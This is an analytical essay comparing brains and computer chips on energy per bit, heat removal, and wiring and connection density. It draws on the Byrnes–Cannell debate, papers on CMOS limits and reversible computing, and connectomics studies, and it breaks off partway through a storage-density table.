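In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes disputes the wire estimate on the grounds that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. For example, all the digital information on Earth travels around the Sun every year using almost no energy.

A bit on a chip wire is a voltage. To change it, the chip has to charge or discharge the wire, which acts as a capacitor together with the metal around it. Each change turns ½CV² into heat, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. A typical chip wire has about 0.2 picofarads of capacitance per millimetre, so a 1-volt signal loses

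½ × 2 × 10^-13 × 1² = 10^-13 joules

or 100 fJ per millimetre, the same as Cannell's figure. At half a volt the loss falls to 25. The quantum wavelength of an electron doesn't come into it.

Byrnes thinks chips lose this much energy because transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, and designers use the same voltage on the wires. A receiver could pick a signal out of the electrical noise at around 0.7 millivolts. Since the energy loss is proportional to the square of the voltage, wires use close to a million times more energy than they need.

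To save that energy, engineers would need billions of tiny voltage converters between wires and transistors, or another kind of switch that works at a millivolt. Byrnes lists several candidates, including mechanical relays and stacks of crystals that turn a small voltage into a larger one. He considers most of them physically sound but doesn't expect any in commercial chips soon.

He also rejects the idea that a wire copies a bit from tile to tile. Copying takes energy because the original and the blank start with four possible combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11) and end with two (00 and 11). But a signal crosses a 0.1-millimetre wire in about a picosecond, while the voltage takes about 100 picoseconds to rise, so it rises along the whole wire together. The wire's parts never hold different bits, so there are no combinations to eliminate.

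Byrnes accepts that each message might take up to 20 kT of energy, about half an electronvolt, whatever the distance. He and Cannell therefore roughly agree on the energy needed to send a bit one nanometre, but their estimates for a millimetre differ by a factor of about two million.

The user spxtr tested Cannell's figure on a real cable, following a suggestion by Ege Erdil. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces the calculation, which uses 100 metres of a rigid coaxial cable called LDF5-50A. At 5 gigahertz the cable weakens a signal by 10.9 decibels. If 1 watt goes in, then:

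- The power that arrives is 10^(−1.09) ≈ 0.08 watts, so about 0.92 watts turn into heat.
- Thermal noise at 100°C across a 5-gigahertz band is about 2.6 × 10^-11 watts.
- The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most data a noisy channel can carry as the bandwidth times log₂(1 + signal/noise). Here that is 5 × 10^9 × 31.6, or about 1.6 × 10^11 bits per second.
- The heat per bit is 0.92 ÷ (1.6 × 10^11) ≈ 5.8 × 10^-12 joules. Over 100,000 millimetres, that is about 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre.

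Spxtr's own rounding gave 0.05. Either figure is well under a hundredth of Cannell's lowest estimate for a wire. Reducing the input signal to a milliwatt cuts heat a thousandfold but capacity by only about a third, so the energy required drops below 0.0001 fJ.

Cannell objected that he had been writing about the wires inside dense devices, and that real coaxial links seem to use 1 to 5 fJ per bit per millimetre. Spxtr replied that those figures include the powered electronics at each end.

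The cable shows that no law forces every wire to lose a certain amount of energy per nanometre, but it is too thick to use in a chip. It is over two centimetres across, and tens of billions of chip wires would fit in its cross-section. Its thickness gives it a low resistance, so a signal travels along it as a wave and most of the energy can reach the far end. A chip wire tens of nanometres wide has a high resistance, and the chip turns the full ½CV² into heat each time it changes the wire's voltage.

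Merkle estimates that a spike loses about 5 fJ per millimetre of myelinated axon. That is half of Cannell's lowest figure if the spike carries one bit, and even less per bit if it carries more. Myelinated axons also achieve this low loss by being thick.

Cannell later wrote that he regretted calling the wire energy "fundamental." He had meant a trade-off that applies when engineers pack devices as tightly as possible and represent each bit with a single electron. Larger representations, such as electromagnetic waves in a cable, can use much less energy. He still takes it as evidence of a real barrier that evolution and engineers arrived at similar wire energies using very different materials. Byrnes thinks the match between Cannell's formula and real chips is a coincidence, and his own formula predicts the same losses without assuming a barrier.

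Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organised the prize, had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas. By July 2023, when he announced the awards, he was much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He described himself as a layman and gave prizes for moving the debate forward, not for being right. Byrnes, Erdil and DaemonicSigil received $150 each.

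The critics have the stronger argument about wires. Low-voltage signalling may never become practical, but the obstacle is the transistor at the end of the wire, not the wire itself.

### A brain at 1.26 times the limit

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, report a far more flattering result, that the brain's computing uses only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. Their model groups neurons into "neural spheres" that store information as repeating patterns of spikes. They estimate that a human brain built this way could perform 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second, and assume each one erases 128 bits. The least power for that is

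6.24 × 10^18 × 128 × 3.0 × 10^-21 ≈ 2.4 watts

They put the power the brain spends on computing and communication at 3 watts, and 3 divided by 2.37 (the unrounded figure) is 1.26.

The result depends on the number of operations, which Ma and Guo derive from how much information the brain could store. To count the possible patterns, they assume that a neuron can distinguish times as short as the Planck time, 5 × 10^-44 seconds. A spike lasts about 10^40 times as long. At Planck-time resolution, the timing of one input can carry up to 138 bits, compared with about four bits at a resolution of one millisecond.

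They also assume that groups of neurons nest inside larger groups in a way that multiplies the storage. Their conservative estimate drops the nesting but keeps the Planck time, and gives about 900 times less storage. With this lower figure, the same formula gives a minimum power of 2.6 milliwatts, and the brain uses more than 1,000 times that.

The closeness of Ma and Guo's result to the limit is very weak evidence for their model, although they take it as support. They could choose the model's time resolution freely, and different choices can give almost any result.

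### How much room chips have left

If about a tenth of a Rubin GPU's transistors switch in each cycle, the chip and its memory use 170 to 330 eV per switching event. That is 9,000 to 18,000 times the Landauer limit, and a few hundred times Cannell's minimum of 1 eV for a reliable bit. Cannell found a similar figure for GPUs in 2021 but thought the real gap was closer to a factor of ten, because every transistor also needs wires.

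Yudkowsky asked how GPUs could be near the limit when analogue chips were expected to do the same arithmetic with 100 times less energy. Cannell answered that a GPU's transistors can be fairly close to their minimum even if the GPU as a whole runs neural networks inefficiently. He estimated that fetching one 8-bit weight from off-chip memory takes about 10^-11 joules, or 10,000 times his minimum for multiplying by it.

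Estimates of how much conventional chips can still improve vary widely. Cannell cites Ralph Cavin and colleagues' model of CMOS, the standard technology for making chips. He takes it to imply that a GPU at the end of its development could have 100 times as many transistors as a 2021 GPU but be only about three times as energy-efficient. Running all those transistors at full speed would use an unrealistic 10 kilowatts.

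Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave a much more optimistic estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). They added up the energy a chip needs to switch its transistors and charge its wires, plus the energy lost to leakage. Their central estimate for the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. A Rubin GPU at peak 4-bit speed performs about 1.9 × 10^13 operations per joule, counting only the chip and its memory, so the limit is about 240 times higher.

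Counting a 4-bit multiply-accumulate as two operations, the limit for ordinary irreversible chips is about 2,700 eV per multiply-accumulate. The brain uses between 70 and 670 times as much per synaptic event. If the two are a fair match, such chips could eventually become far more efficient than brains at this kind of work, contrary to Cannell's claim. But the comparison favors the chips, because a synapse also stores and adjusts its weight, and today's machines use much of their energy moving weights to the arithmetic units.

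### Reversible computing

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) describes reversible computing, the exception that Cannell sets aside, as combining algorithms whose steps can run backwards with hardware that loses almost no energy.

An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so you often can't tell from its output what the inputs were. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover them. Intermediate results therefore pile up, and the machine clears them by copying out the answer and then running the computation in reverse.

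The hardware has to move charge slowly to waste little energy. If a circuit with resistance R charges a wire of capacitance C to voltage V over a time t much longer than RC, it loses roughly (RC/t) × CV² of energy and can recover most of the rest. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss by a factor of ten, but the machine then needs ten times as many circuits to do the same work per second. Transistors also leak current even when idle, which limits how slowly the machine can usefully run.

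In 2023 Cannell dismissed reversible computing as roughly one researcher, Frank, and some graduate students. The field has since attracted some commercial interest. Frank left Sandia National Laboratories for Vaire Computing, a start-up trying to build reversible chips with ordinary CMOS manufacturing. IEEE Spectrum reported in early 2025 that Vaire was preparing a prototype that would recover energy from an arithmetic circuit, and hoped to bring a processor for AI inference to market in 2027. Vaire's long-term target is a 4,000-fold improvement over conventional chips, well past the limit that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate for ordinary CMOS. The prototype would still be far from that target, because a full processor also has to time its power supply precisely across billions of transistors and get its data from memory.

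## Waste heat and the shape of computing hardware

Nearly all the energy that a brain or a chip uses ends up as heat. A data centre's operators can buy more energy, but the heat also has to get out of the circuits, and how easily it does depends on their shape. Circuits produce heat throughout their volume. Unless a fluid carries it away from the inside, it can leave only through the surface. Doubling every dimension of a solid block gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface area.

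The inside of the block heats up even faster than the surface. If a ball of radius R produces q watts per cubic metre and its material has thermal conductivity k, the centre is hotter than the surface by

qR² / 6k

Doubling the radius therefore quadruples the temperature difference, even if each cubic centimetre produces the same heat as before.

### Power density

The brain's 20 watts are spread over about 1,300 cubic centimetres. A Rubin GPU uses 1,800 watts, and its two dies have a combined area of 16 square centimetres, or a volume of 1.6 cubic centimetres if they are a millimetre thick. The GPU figures below are slightly too high, because some of the 1,800 watts goes to the memory chips beside the dies.

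| | Watts per cubic centimetre | Watts per square centimetre of surface |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Rubin GPU dies (one face) | 1,100 | 110 |
| Rack of 72 Rubin GPUs | 0.14 | – |
| Brain shrunk to a tenth of its width, still using 20 W | 15 | 3.5 |

The dies produce about 73,000 times as much heat per cubic centimetre as the brain, but the rack produces only about nine times as much. Cooling equipment, power supplies, cables and empty space take up most of a rack's volume.

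Nobody could build a solid block of circuitry as dense as those dies and as large as a brain, because it would melt. It would produce 1.5 megawatts of heat. With silicon's conductivity of about 150 watts per metre per degree, the formula gives a centre more than 5,000°C hotter than the surface, and silicon melts at 1,414°C.

### How blood cools the brain

Silicon conducts heat about 300 times better than brain tissue. Without blood flow, the centre of a brain producing 20 watts would eventually be about 24°C hotter than its surface.

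*Heat, Hydration and the Human Brain, Heart and Skeletal Muscles* puts the brain's blood supply at rest at about 750 millilitres a minute, or 12.5 millilitres a second. It takes about 3.8 joules to warm a millilitre of blood by 1°C, so if the blood carries off all 20 watts, it warms by

20 ÷ (12.5 × 3.8) ≈ 0.42°C

Measurements agree fairly well with this. *Measurement of Healthy Adult Brain Temperature Using 1H Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy Thermometry* cites a study of volunteers in which blood leaving the brain was about 0.3°C warmer than blood arriving. *Brain temperature and its fundamental properties* gives the brain's heat output as 0.66 joules per minute per gram, which comes to about 15 watts for a whole brain and a 0.31°C rise in blood temperature.

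Karbowski (2009), in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, compares the brain to an engine with a liquid coolant. In his model, the temperature deep inside a large brain depends on how much heat each cubic centimetre produces and how much blood flows through it, but not on the brain's size. For every mammal he analysed except the mouse, the deep brain is only 0.1 to 0.2°C warmer than the incoming blood. He concludes that heat would not prevent brains from growing beyond 5 kilograms, the mass of the largest known.

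The outermost few millimetres of the brain are cooler than the blood, so the blood warms the tissue there. Karbowski finds that blood warms the brain overall, but he counts only about 5.5 watts of heat, from ion pumps in the grey matter. The measured rise in blood temperature suggests that blood removes more heat than it delivers.

Blood can't cool the deep brain below the blood's own temperature. Nybo, Wanscher and Secher (2014), in *Influence of intranasal and carotid cooling on cerebral temperature balance and oxygenation*, tried to cool the brains of six men from outside. An hour of cooling inside the nose lowered the temperature of the blood leaving the brain by 0.3°C, but the arterial blood cooled just as much. Cooling the skin over the neck arteries for 15 minutes did not cool the blood leaving the brain.

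### Does heat keep the brain from being smaller?

Cannell thinks the brain's synapses and wiring could fit into a brain with a tenth of the radius, and perhaps a hundredth. In *Brain Efficiency* he argues that the need for cooling is part of the reason it is larger. He starts with the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which relates the power P that an ideal radiator gives off to its area A and absolute temperature T:

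P/A = σT⁴, where σ = 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin⁴

Cannell assumes that the brain uses 10 watts and has a surface area of 0.01 square metres. This gives 1,000 watts per square metre and a temperature of about 91°C, though he notes that the brain would reach this temperature only without active cooling. By his figures, shrinking the brain's radius tenfold at the same power would raise the temperature to about 1,180 kelvin, and shrinking it a hundredfold would raise it to 3,750 kelvin.

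A human brain's surface is too small to keep it cool by radiation alone at room temperature. A sphere of 1.3 litres, roughly the brain's volume, has a radius of 6.8 centimetres and a surface of about 0.058 square metres. If it produced 20 watts and lost heat only by radiation, it would settle at 7°C in empty space. In a room at 20°C, it would also absorb radiation from the walls and would reach about 68°C, which is hot enough to destroy brain tissue.

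Brains and chips lose little of their heat by radiation. If a Rubin GPU's dies could lose heat only by radiating it from one face, they would reach more than 1,800°C. A coolant carries the heat away, which keeps them from melting.

Cannell's argument would be better if it were about how much coolant a smaller brain would need. A brain with a tenth of the radius would have a volume of 1.3 cubic centimetres. If it still used 20 watts, each square centimetre of its surface would give off about a thirtieth as much heat as a square centimetre of a Rubin die, and an ordinary cold plate could easily remove that heat. But tissue conducts heat so poorly that, without blood flow, the centre would be more than 200°C hotter than the surface. In a silicon ball of the same size and power, the difference would be less than 1°C.

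To stay as cool as a full-size brain, the shrunken brain would need blood equal to nearly ten times its own volume every second, and the vessels to carry that blood wouldn't fit inside it. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that capillaries take up 1–2% of the volume of the cortex. If that holds for the whole brain, a full-size brain has 13 to 26 cubic centimetres of capillaries, at least ten times the volume of the shrunken brain. Blood also delivers oxygen, which the brain can't store, so oxygen supply would be as much of a problem as cooling.

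This still assumes that the smaller brain uses the same power, as Cannell does for the energy used by synapses. Making every fibre ten times thinner and shorter would reduce the membrane area 100-fold and the volume 1,000-fold. If ion pumps use most of the energy, power would fall roughly in line with membrane area, so each cubic centimetre would produce about ten times as much heat, instead of 1,000 times.

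Karbowski's calculations suggest that if axons evolved to be thinner, they would reach other limits before heat became dangerous. Cortical axons average 0.3 micrometres thick. He calculates that they could shrink to 0.026 micrometres or less before the deep brain became 5°C hotter than the blood. He cites earlier work showing that random electrical noise sets a limit of 0.1 micrometres, and that the space needed for an axon's molecular parts sets one of 0.06.

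Cannell's claim holds only to the extent that a very small brain couldn't use 20 watts if it had to rely on blood for cooling. That doesn't explain why the brain is its present size, and it applies even less to the brains in vats that Byrnes imagined. A coolant that entered at 1°C and left at 37°C could remove 20 watts at a flow of about 9 millilitres a minute, around 1% of the brain's blood flow, though the tissue would still need oxygen.

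### Flat chips and dark silicon

A processor is a thin sheet partly because that gives heat a short way out. A temperature difference of only about 7°C is enough to drive 110 watts per square centimetre through a millimetre of silicon. A cold plate on the other side can then pass the heat to a liquid. If the liquid is water and it warms by 10°C, a flow of 2.6 litres a minute can remove 1,800 watts. That flow is about three and a half times the brain's blood flow, but it removes 90 times as much heat because the water can warm up much more than blood can.

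Current heat sinks can transfer a lot of heat without getting much hotter than their surroundings. *M3D-FLOW* (2026), a design study for a stacked chip, assumes a sink that warms by 0.01°C for every watt it removes. It says this is consistent with tested liquid-cooled sinks, which have very fine channels and need only 0.05 to 0.35 watts of pumping power. Such a sink would be 18°C warmer than its surroundings when removing a Rubin GPU's 1,800 watts.

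The limit on heat per square centimetre also affects how many transistors can work at once. Until the mid-2000s, engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank transistors, so a square centimetre of chip used about the same power even as it held more of them. Then voltages stopped falling as quickly, mainly because transistors leak more current when designed to switch at lower voltages. Circuits still use less electricity as they shrink, but their electricity use falls more slowly than their size, so each new generation tends to produce more heat per square centimetre. Stanford Medicine's *Mind in the machine* overstates the slowdown when it says that circuits now use the same amount of electricity as they shrink.

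If the cooling can't keep up, designers have to slow the chip down or leave part of it idle ("dark silicon"). Cannell expects dark silicon, "crazy cooling designs" or both as chips approach their limits. The future GPU in the last section would have 100 times as many transistors and three times the energy efficiency, so at the same clock speed it would produce about 33 times as much heat. With today's cooling, only about 3% of the transistors that would otherwise be running could run at once.

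The effect also appears in chips that compute inside their memory. *Computing In Spintronic Memory* (2026) compares the temperatures of magnetic memory arrays with a limit of 125°C. An array running a neural network that left much of it unused stayed about as cool as one running a multiplication task at low utilisation. For a task that used the whole array, the paper tests thermal throttling, which slows a chip when it gets too hot.

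Designers can use dark silicon for memory, which needs little power while it only stores data, or for specialised circuits that run at different times. Brains are similar in that most of their synapses are idle at any moment.

### Stacking chips

Stacking layers of circuitry shortens the wires between them, but it also sends more heat through the same surface. Suppose N layers each produce p watts per square centimetre, and heat can leave only at the bottom. The bottom layer has to pass on the heat from all N layers, the next one the heat from N − 1, and so on. If each layer has thermal resistance r, the top layer is hotter than the heat sink by

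p × r × N(N + 1)/2

If each layer of a stacked chip produces 30 watts of heat per square centimetre and has a thermal resistance of 0.1°C per watt per square centimetre, the temperature rises by 9°C with two layers and by 360°C with fifteen. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) proposes stacking memristors, devices that store a weight as electrical resistance, and identifies heat as what limits the number of layers.

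Stacked memory is already common in accelerators because memory produces much less heat than logic. Even so, *Neural Network Surrogate Model for Junction Temperature and Hotspot Position* (2025) reports that heat can build up in these stacks because the vertical connections often conduct it poorly. Stacking memory directly on a busy processor is harder. *Tasa* (2025) simulates such chips running language models and finds that they get hotter than flat ones, especially at the centre of the logic layer. Moving the processor cores further apart helps but wastes area, so the study proposes mixing different kinds of core to spread the heat.

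*M3D-FLOW* reduces heat at its source by representing numbers as random streams of bits, so that a simple logic gate can multiply them. In simulation, with surroundings at 45°C, the memory above the logic peaked at 58.3°C, below its limit of 85°C. A rival design also stayed within safe temperatures by spreading the logic over a larger area, but this loses some of the compactness that makes stacking attractive.

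*TensorPool* (2026) describes a processor made of two stacked logic dies with a power density of 30 watts per square centimetre, about a quarter of a Rubin die's. Its designers did no detailed thermal analysis, but rely on earlier studies to argue that the chip wouldn't need to slow down. They also cite a 15-layer stack that carried heat through diamond paths and stayed below 125°C at up to 89 watts per square centimetre per layer. If every layer ran at that rate, about 1,300 watts would leave through each square centimetre at the bottom. With a heat sink at 45°C, each layer's thermal resistance would have to be less than a tenth of that in the earlier example, by the formula above.

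### Boahen's scaling argument

Boahen (2022), in *Dendrocentric learning for synthetic intelligence*, examines how heat production changes as a three-dimensional network grows. He assumes that wires fill most of the space, that sending signals along them takes most of the energy, and that this energy is proportional to the distance the signals travel. Total wire length then determines both the network's size and the heat it produces when a fixed share of its units signal.

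For a network of M units, with the number of connections per unit growing so that the wire per synapse stays constant, he derives these relations:

| | Flat chip | Three-dimensional chip |
|---|---|---|
| Connections per unit | M | √M |
| Total wire, and heat if a fixed share of units signal | M² | M^1.5 |
| Surface that can lose heat | M² | M |
| Heat per unit of surface | constant | √M |
| Share of units that can signal without overheating | constant | 1/√M |
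| Heat with that share signalling | M² | M |

If the network has 100 times as many units, a flat chip produces 10,000 times as much heat and has 10,000 times as much surface to lose it through. A three-dimensional chip produces only 1,000 times as much heat, but its surface is just 100 times as large. It stays at the same temperature only if the share of its units that signal falls to a tenth of its previous value, which limits the increase in heat to 100-fold.

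Boahen calculates that the flat chip's energy use grows as M² even when its units have only √M connections, as in the three-dimensional chip. The flat chip's extra connections per unit in the table therefore don't make the comparison unfair.

In the three-dimensional network, each layer has about √M units, so only a fixed number of them can signal at once, however large the layer becomes. Stanford University's *Current Projects*, a page from Boahen's laboratory, describes this limit as forcing a stacked processor to work serially. Boahen therefore wants each signal to carry more information. When one unit signals in a layer of 1,024, its position conveys 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. His dendrite model is meant to read such codes.

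Chiel and colleagues use Boahen's result to contrast accelerators, whose energy use grows with the square of the number of neurons, with brains, whose energy use grows in proportion to that number. The claim about brains fits the evidence in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* that energy use per neuron is roughly the same across mammals. But heat probably isn't the reason brains scale this way, since Karbowski finds that they are far from overheating.

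Boahen's limit also depends on heat leaving through the outside of the chip. Blood removes heat throughout the brain's volume, and a chip with coolant channels between its layers could do the same. At a Rubin die's power density, 5.4 millilitres of water a second could remove the heat from a cubic centimetre of circuitry if the water warmed by 50°C. The channels would take up space that the chip needs for vertical wiring, and the flow would have to reach every layer evenly, since any part it missed would quickly overheat.

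## Connection density: wiring, fan-out and memory

Coolant channels would take up space needed for wires, which already fill most of a brain. A cortical neuron receives thousands of connections, each needing its own stretch of axon, whereas a gate on a chip receives signals from only a few others.

### Synapses per cubic millimetre

In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) counted synapses in about a cubic millimetre of human cortex. Surgeons had removed the tissue from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach the tissue beneath it. The researchers cut the sample into 5,019 slices about 34 nanometres thick, imaged them with an electron microscope, and trained software to trace the cells and find the synapses. After correcting for the software's errors, they estimated that the sample had about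 153 million synapses in 1.05 cubic millimetres, or 146 million per cubic millimetre.

Synapses are denser in mouse cortex. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, found 524 million synapses in a block measuring 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres, or about 565 million per cubic millimetre. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* gives approximate mouse figures of a billion synapses and at least 4 kilometres of axon per cubic millimetre.

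The human cortex has about 600 cubic centimetres of grey matter, so at the human density of 146 million synapses per cubic millimetre it would hold about 9 × 10^13 synapses. This rough estimate supports the low end of the baseline range of 10^14 to 10^15 for the whole brain, though it extrapolates from one sample of one region.

The human sample contained about 16,000 neurons, with an average of roughly 9,500 synapses each. Most of a neuron's synapses come from different cells. In the automated data, 96% of the axons that reached a neuron made only one synapse on it. The software often breaks axons into pieces, which inflates that figure, so Shapson-Coe and colleagues corrected one axon by hand. Of its 397 partners, 72% received a single synapse and one received 53.

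Outgoing connections are just as numerous. The longest excitatory axon that Bae and colleagues traced ran for 18.9 millimetres and made 2,483 synapses, or one every 7.6 micrometres. Merkle assumed one synapse per millimetre in his calculation.

A typical logic gate has two to four inputs and drives only a few other gates. Each additional gate it drives adds capacitance to charge, which slows it down. If each gate drives four others, a signal needs seven levels of gates to reach 10,000 destinations. Adding up 10,000 inputs two at a time takes 14 levels of adders.

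An artificial unit with 10,000 inputs has about as many as a cortical neuron, but its connections exist only in software. A layer of 10,000 such units requires 100 million multiplications, which a Rubin GPU spreads over at least 23 clock cycles, reusing the same few million multipliers in each cycle.

### What wiring costs a brain

Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002), in *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits*, calculated what fraction of the cortex's volume should be wiring, meaning axons and dendrites. Thicker wiring carries signals better, but it also pushes synapses apart, so signals must travel further. The best compromise gives wiring three-fifths of the volume, which is close to what the researchers measured in real tissue.

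In the human sample, axons and dendrites take up about 73% of the volume, excluding myelin and the fluid between cells. This is higher than the figure from Chklovskii and colleagues partly because it includes the spines and axon swellings where synapses form, which they did not count as wire.

Longer connections also take more material and energy. According to *Paying the price for reach* (2025), this is probably one reason brains consist largely of modules with short internal connections. But some connections have to be long, and these take up a larger share of bigger brains.

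Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter of cerebral cortex*, explained how fast that share grows. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Each square millimetre of cortex sends out about the same amount of long-distance fibre, whatever the size of the brain. The total cross-section of these fibres is therefore proportional to the area of the cortex.
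2. The average length of a fibre grows with the width of the brain, or roughly as the cube root of the grey matter's volume G.
3. If the cortex always had the same thickness, its area would be proportional to G. White matter would then grow as G × G^(1/3) = G^(4/3).
4. The cortex is slightly thicker in larger brains, so its area grows only as about G^0.9. This lowers the exponent to 1.23.

Data from 59 mammal species also showed that white matter volume grows as grey matter volume to the power of 1.23, so a brain with ten times as much grey matter has about 17 times as much white matter. On the fitted line, a cortex with 1 cubic centimetre of grey matter has about 0.17 cubic centimetres of white matter, and one with 600 cubic centimetres of grey matter, roughly the human amount, has about 430.

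If this trend continued, a cortex ten times as large as a human one would have more white matter than grey. The giant brains that Byrnes imagined growing in vats would therefore contain a higher proportion of wiring the larger they got. They could still work, but each added cubic centimetre of grey matter would need more white matter than the last.

### Do larger brains make fewer connections per neuron?

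Giving each neuron fewer connections is one way to save on wiring. *Primate neuronal connections are sparse in cortex as compared to mouse* (Wildenberg et al., 2021) compares the primary visual cortex of macaques and mice, using 15,748 reconstructed synapses. Macaque neurons received two to five times fewer synapses than similar mouse neurons. The comparison used 107 macaque neurons and 81 mouse neurons (University of Chicago, *UChicago, Argonne study finds mouse neurons have two to five times more*).

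To look for a reason, the team trained artificial networks of different sizes on cognitive tasks, with a penalty that represented the brain's energy use. Some networks had a penalty on activity, like the energy used to fire a spike, and others had one on creating and maintaining connections. Only the penalty on connections led larger networks to use fewer connections per unit than smaller ones, which matches the difference between the mouse and macaque neurons.

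The model shows that energy costs could produce the pattern, but it can't show that they did, since the team chose the penalties. The pattern also doesn't hold throughout the cortex. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* reports that mouse neurons have more synapses than neurons in the macaque's visual cortex but fewer than neurons in its prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning and working memory. *Pyramidal cells in V1 of African rodents are bigger, more branched* cites data showing that prefrontal neurons have more spines in primates with a larger prefrontal cortex.

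Recent reconstructions also suggest that human neurons have more synapses than mouse neurons. Shapson-Coe and colleagues report that neuron density in their human sample was nearly a tenth of that in the mouse's association cortex. At the synapse density that Bae and colleagues found, a mouse neuron would have about 4,000 synapses, less than half as many as a human neuron. In *Invariant Synapse Density and Neuronal Connectivity Scaling in Primate Neocortical Evolution*, Sherwood, Miller and colleagues (2020) find that synapse density stays about the same across primate species. Larger primate brains tend to have fewer neurons per cubic millimetre, so each neuron must have more synapses.

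Larger brains seem to cut back more consistently on connections between regions. *Cell type-specific connectome predicts distributed working memory activity in the mouse brain* notes that mice have denser connections between cortical areas than macaques do. *Structural Attributes and Principles of the Neocortical Connectome in the Marmoset Monkey* finds that the average strength of these connections rises as brains get smaller. This makes sense if long wires use the most resources.

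### Sharing fast wires

The main reply from electronics is that a machine doesn't need a separate wire for every connection. An axon carries perhaps 10 bits a second and spends most of its time idle. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second can take turns among

10^11 ÷ 10 = 10^10 connections

Ten thousand such links could provide a separate channel for each of 10^14 synapses. A machine would need fewer channels, because all the synapses on one axon receive the same spikes.

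Sharing a wire creates a new problem, because a spike on an axon needs no label. The axon leads only to its own synapses. On a shared link, each message has to identify the neuron that fired, and distinguishing 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits. At one spike per neuron per second, the whole brain would produce

86 × 10^9 × 37 ≈ 3.2 × 10^12 bits per second

That is enough to fill 32 of the links if each message crosses only one. But a message has to reach every part of the machine where the neuron has a target, so the real traffic would be several times higher. Waiting for a turn on a link should add little delay, since each message occupies the link for only 0.4 nanoseconds and a spike lasts about a millisecond.

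The machine also has to look up where each message goes. Storing a 37-bit address with each 8-bit weight takes about 560 terabytes for 10^14 synapses, compared with 100 terabytes for the weights alone. Memory traffic rises by the same factor, because the machine has to fetch an address as well as a weight for every event. Shorter addresses would help where most targets are close together. A 17-bit address can distinguish about 130,000 neighbours and would reduce the total to about 310 terabytes.

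Conventional neural networks avoid storing addresses by connecting every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. The weights are stored in a table, and each weight's position shows which two units it connects. This is very efficient when most of the weights are useful, but a brain connects each neuron to only about one in ten million of the others. A complete table for 86 billion neurons would have 7 × 10^21 entries, nearly all of them zero.

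Electronics can have as many connections as a brain without having as many wires. The remaining difficulty is mostly storing and fetching the information about which neurons connect to which, which in a brain is determined by the shape of its axons.

### Rent's rule

Shared or not, wires have to cross from one part of a machine to another. Rent's rule, named after an IBM engineer who noticed it around 1960, describes how many do. If a block of circuitry contains g gates, the number of connections that cross its boundary is about

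T = t × g^p

where t is the average number of connections per gate. The exponent p depends on how local the wiring is. If p is 1, the number crossing the boundary grows as fast as the number of gates. If p is close to 0, almost all the added wiring stays inside. Processors typically fall between 0.5 and 0.75.

On a flat chip, the boundary of a block is its perimeter, which grows as g^0.5. In three dimensions, the boundary is a surface, which grows as g^(2/3). Suppose p is 0.75 and a block grows to a million times as many gates:

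| | Flat chip | Three-dimensional circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in connections across the boundary | 32,000 times | 32,000 times |
| Growth in the boundary | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| Growth in connections per unit of boundary | 32 times | 3.2 times |

Chip designers relieve the crowding by stacking more than a dozen layers of wire above the transistors and by having many signals share the connections that leave the chip. A brain is already wired in three dimensions, but it still needs more wire per neuron as it grows because its exponent is above two-thirds.

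Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks in Brains and Computer Circuits*, found that the human brain, the worm *C. elegans* and computer chips all follow Rent's rule. The exponent they estimated for the human brain could also account for how white matter outgrows grey matter across mammals. None of the networks used as little wire as possible, which suggests that evolution and engineering both favour more useful connections over minimal wiring.

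Whether a brain has more long-distance connections than a chip depends on whether a gate is compared to a neuron or a synapse. The human sample contained about 10,500 spiny neurons, most of which normally send an axon elsewhere. If each axon enters ten other cubic millimetres, then on average ten axons enter a cubic millimetre for every one that leaves it, giving about 115,000 crossings. A chip block with one gate for each neuron would have 16,000 gates and, with t = 4 and p = 0.6, about 1,300 connections across its boundary, so the brain has nearly 90 times as many. A block with one gate for each synapse would have 150 million gates and about 320,000 connections, so the brain has about a third as many.

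### Storing a weight and using it

Olin-Ammentorp estimates the human brain's memory at 59 to 590 terabytes, based on 4.7 bits per synapse. That is 200 to 2,000 times the memory of the largest accelerator he surveyed, which holds 288 gigabytes, the same as a Rubin GPU. AMD's competing MI455X holds 432 gigabytes, which reduces the ratio to between 140 and 1,400.

Some digital storage is much denser than the brain. A microSD card is 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres and can hold a terabyte. Fifty-nine of them would match the low estimate of the brain's storage capacity and take up about 10 cubic centimetres, less than a hundredth of the brain's volume. But a card reads perhaps 150 megabytes a second, so a program would need nearly two hours to use every weight on it once.

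The table compares storage density with the time needed to use everything stored. The entry for memory beside the processor assumes that each of a Rubin GPU's eight stacks occupies about 100 cubic millimetres. The entry for on-chip memory assumes that every transistor in the GPU's dies stores data, at six transistors per bit, so it is an upper limit.

| Storage | Megabytes per cubic millimetre | Time to use every weight once |
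|---|---|---|
| Human cortex, 4.7 bits per synapse | 86 | about a second, on average |
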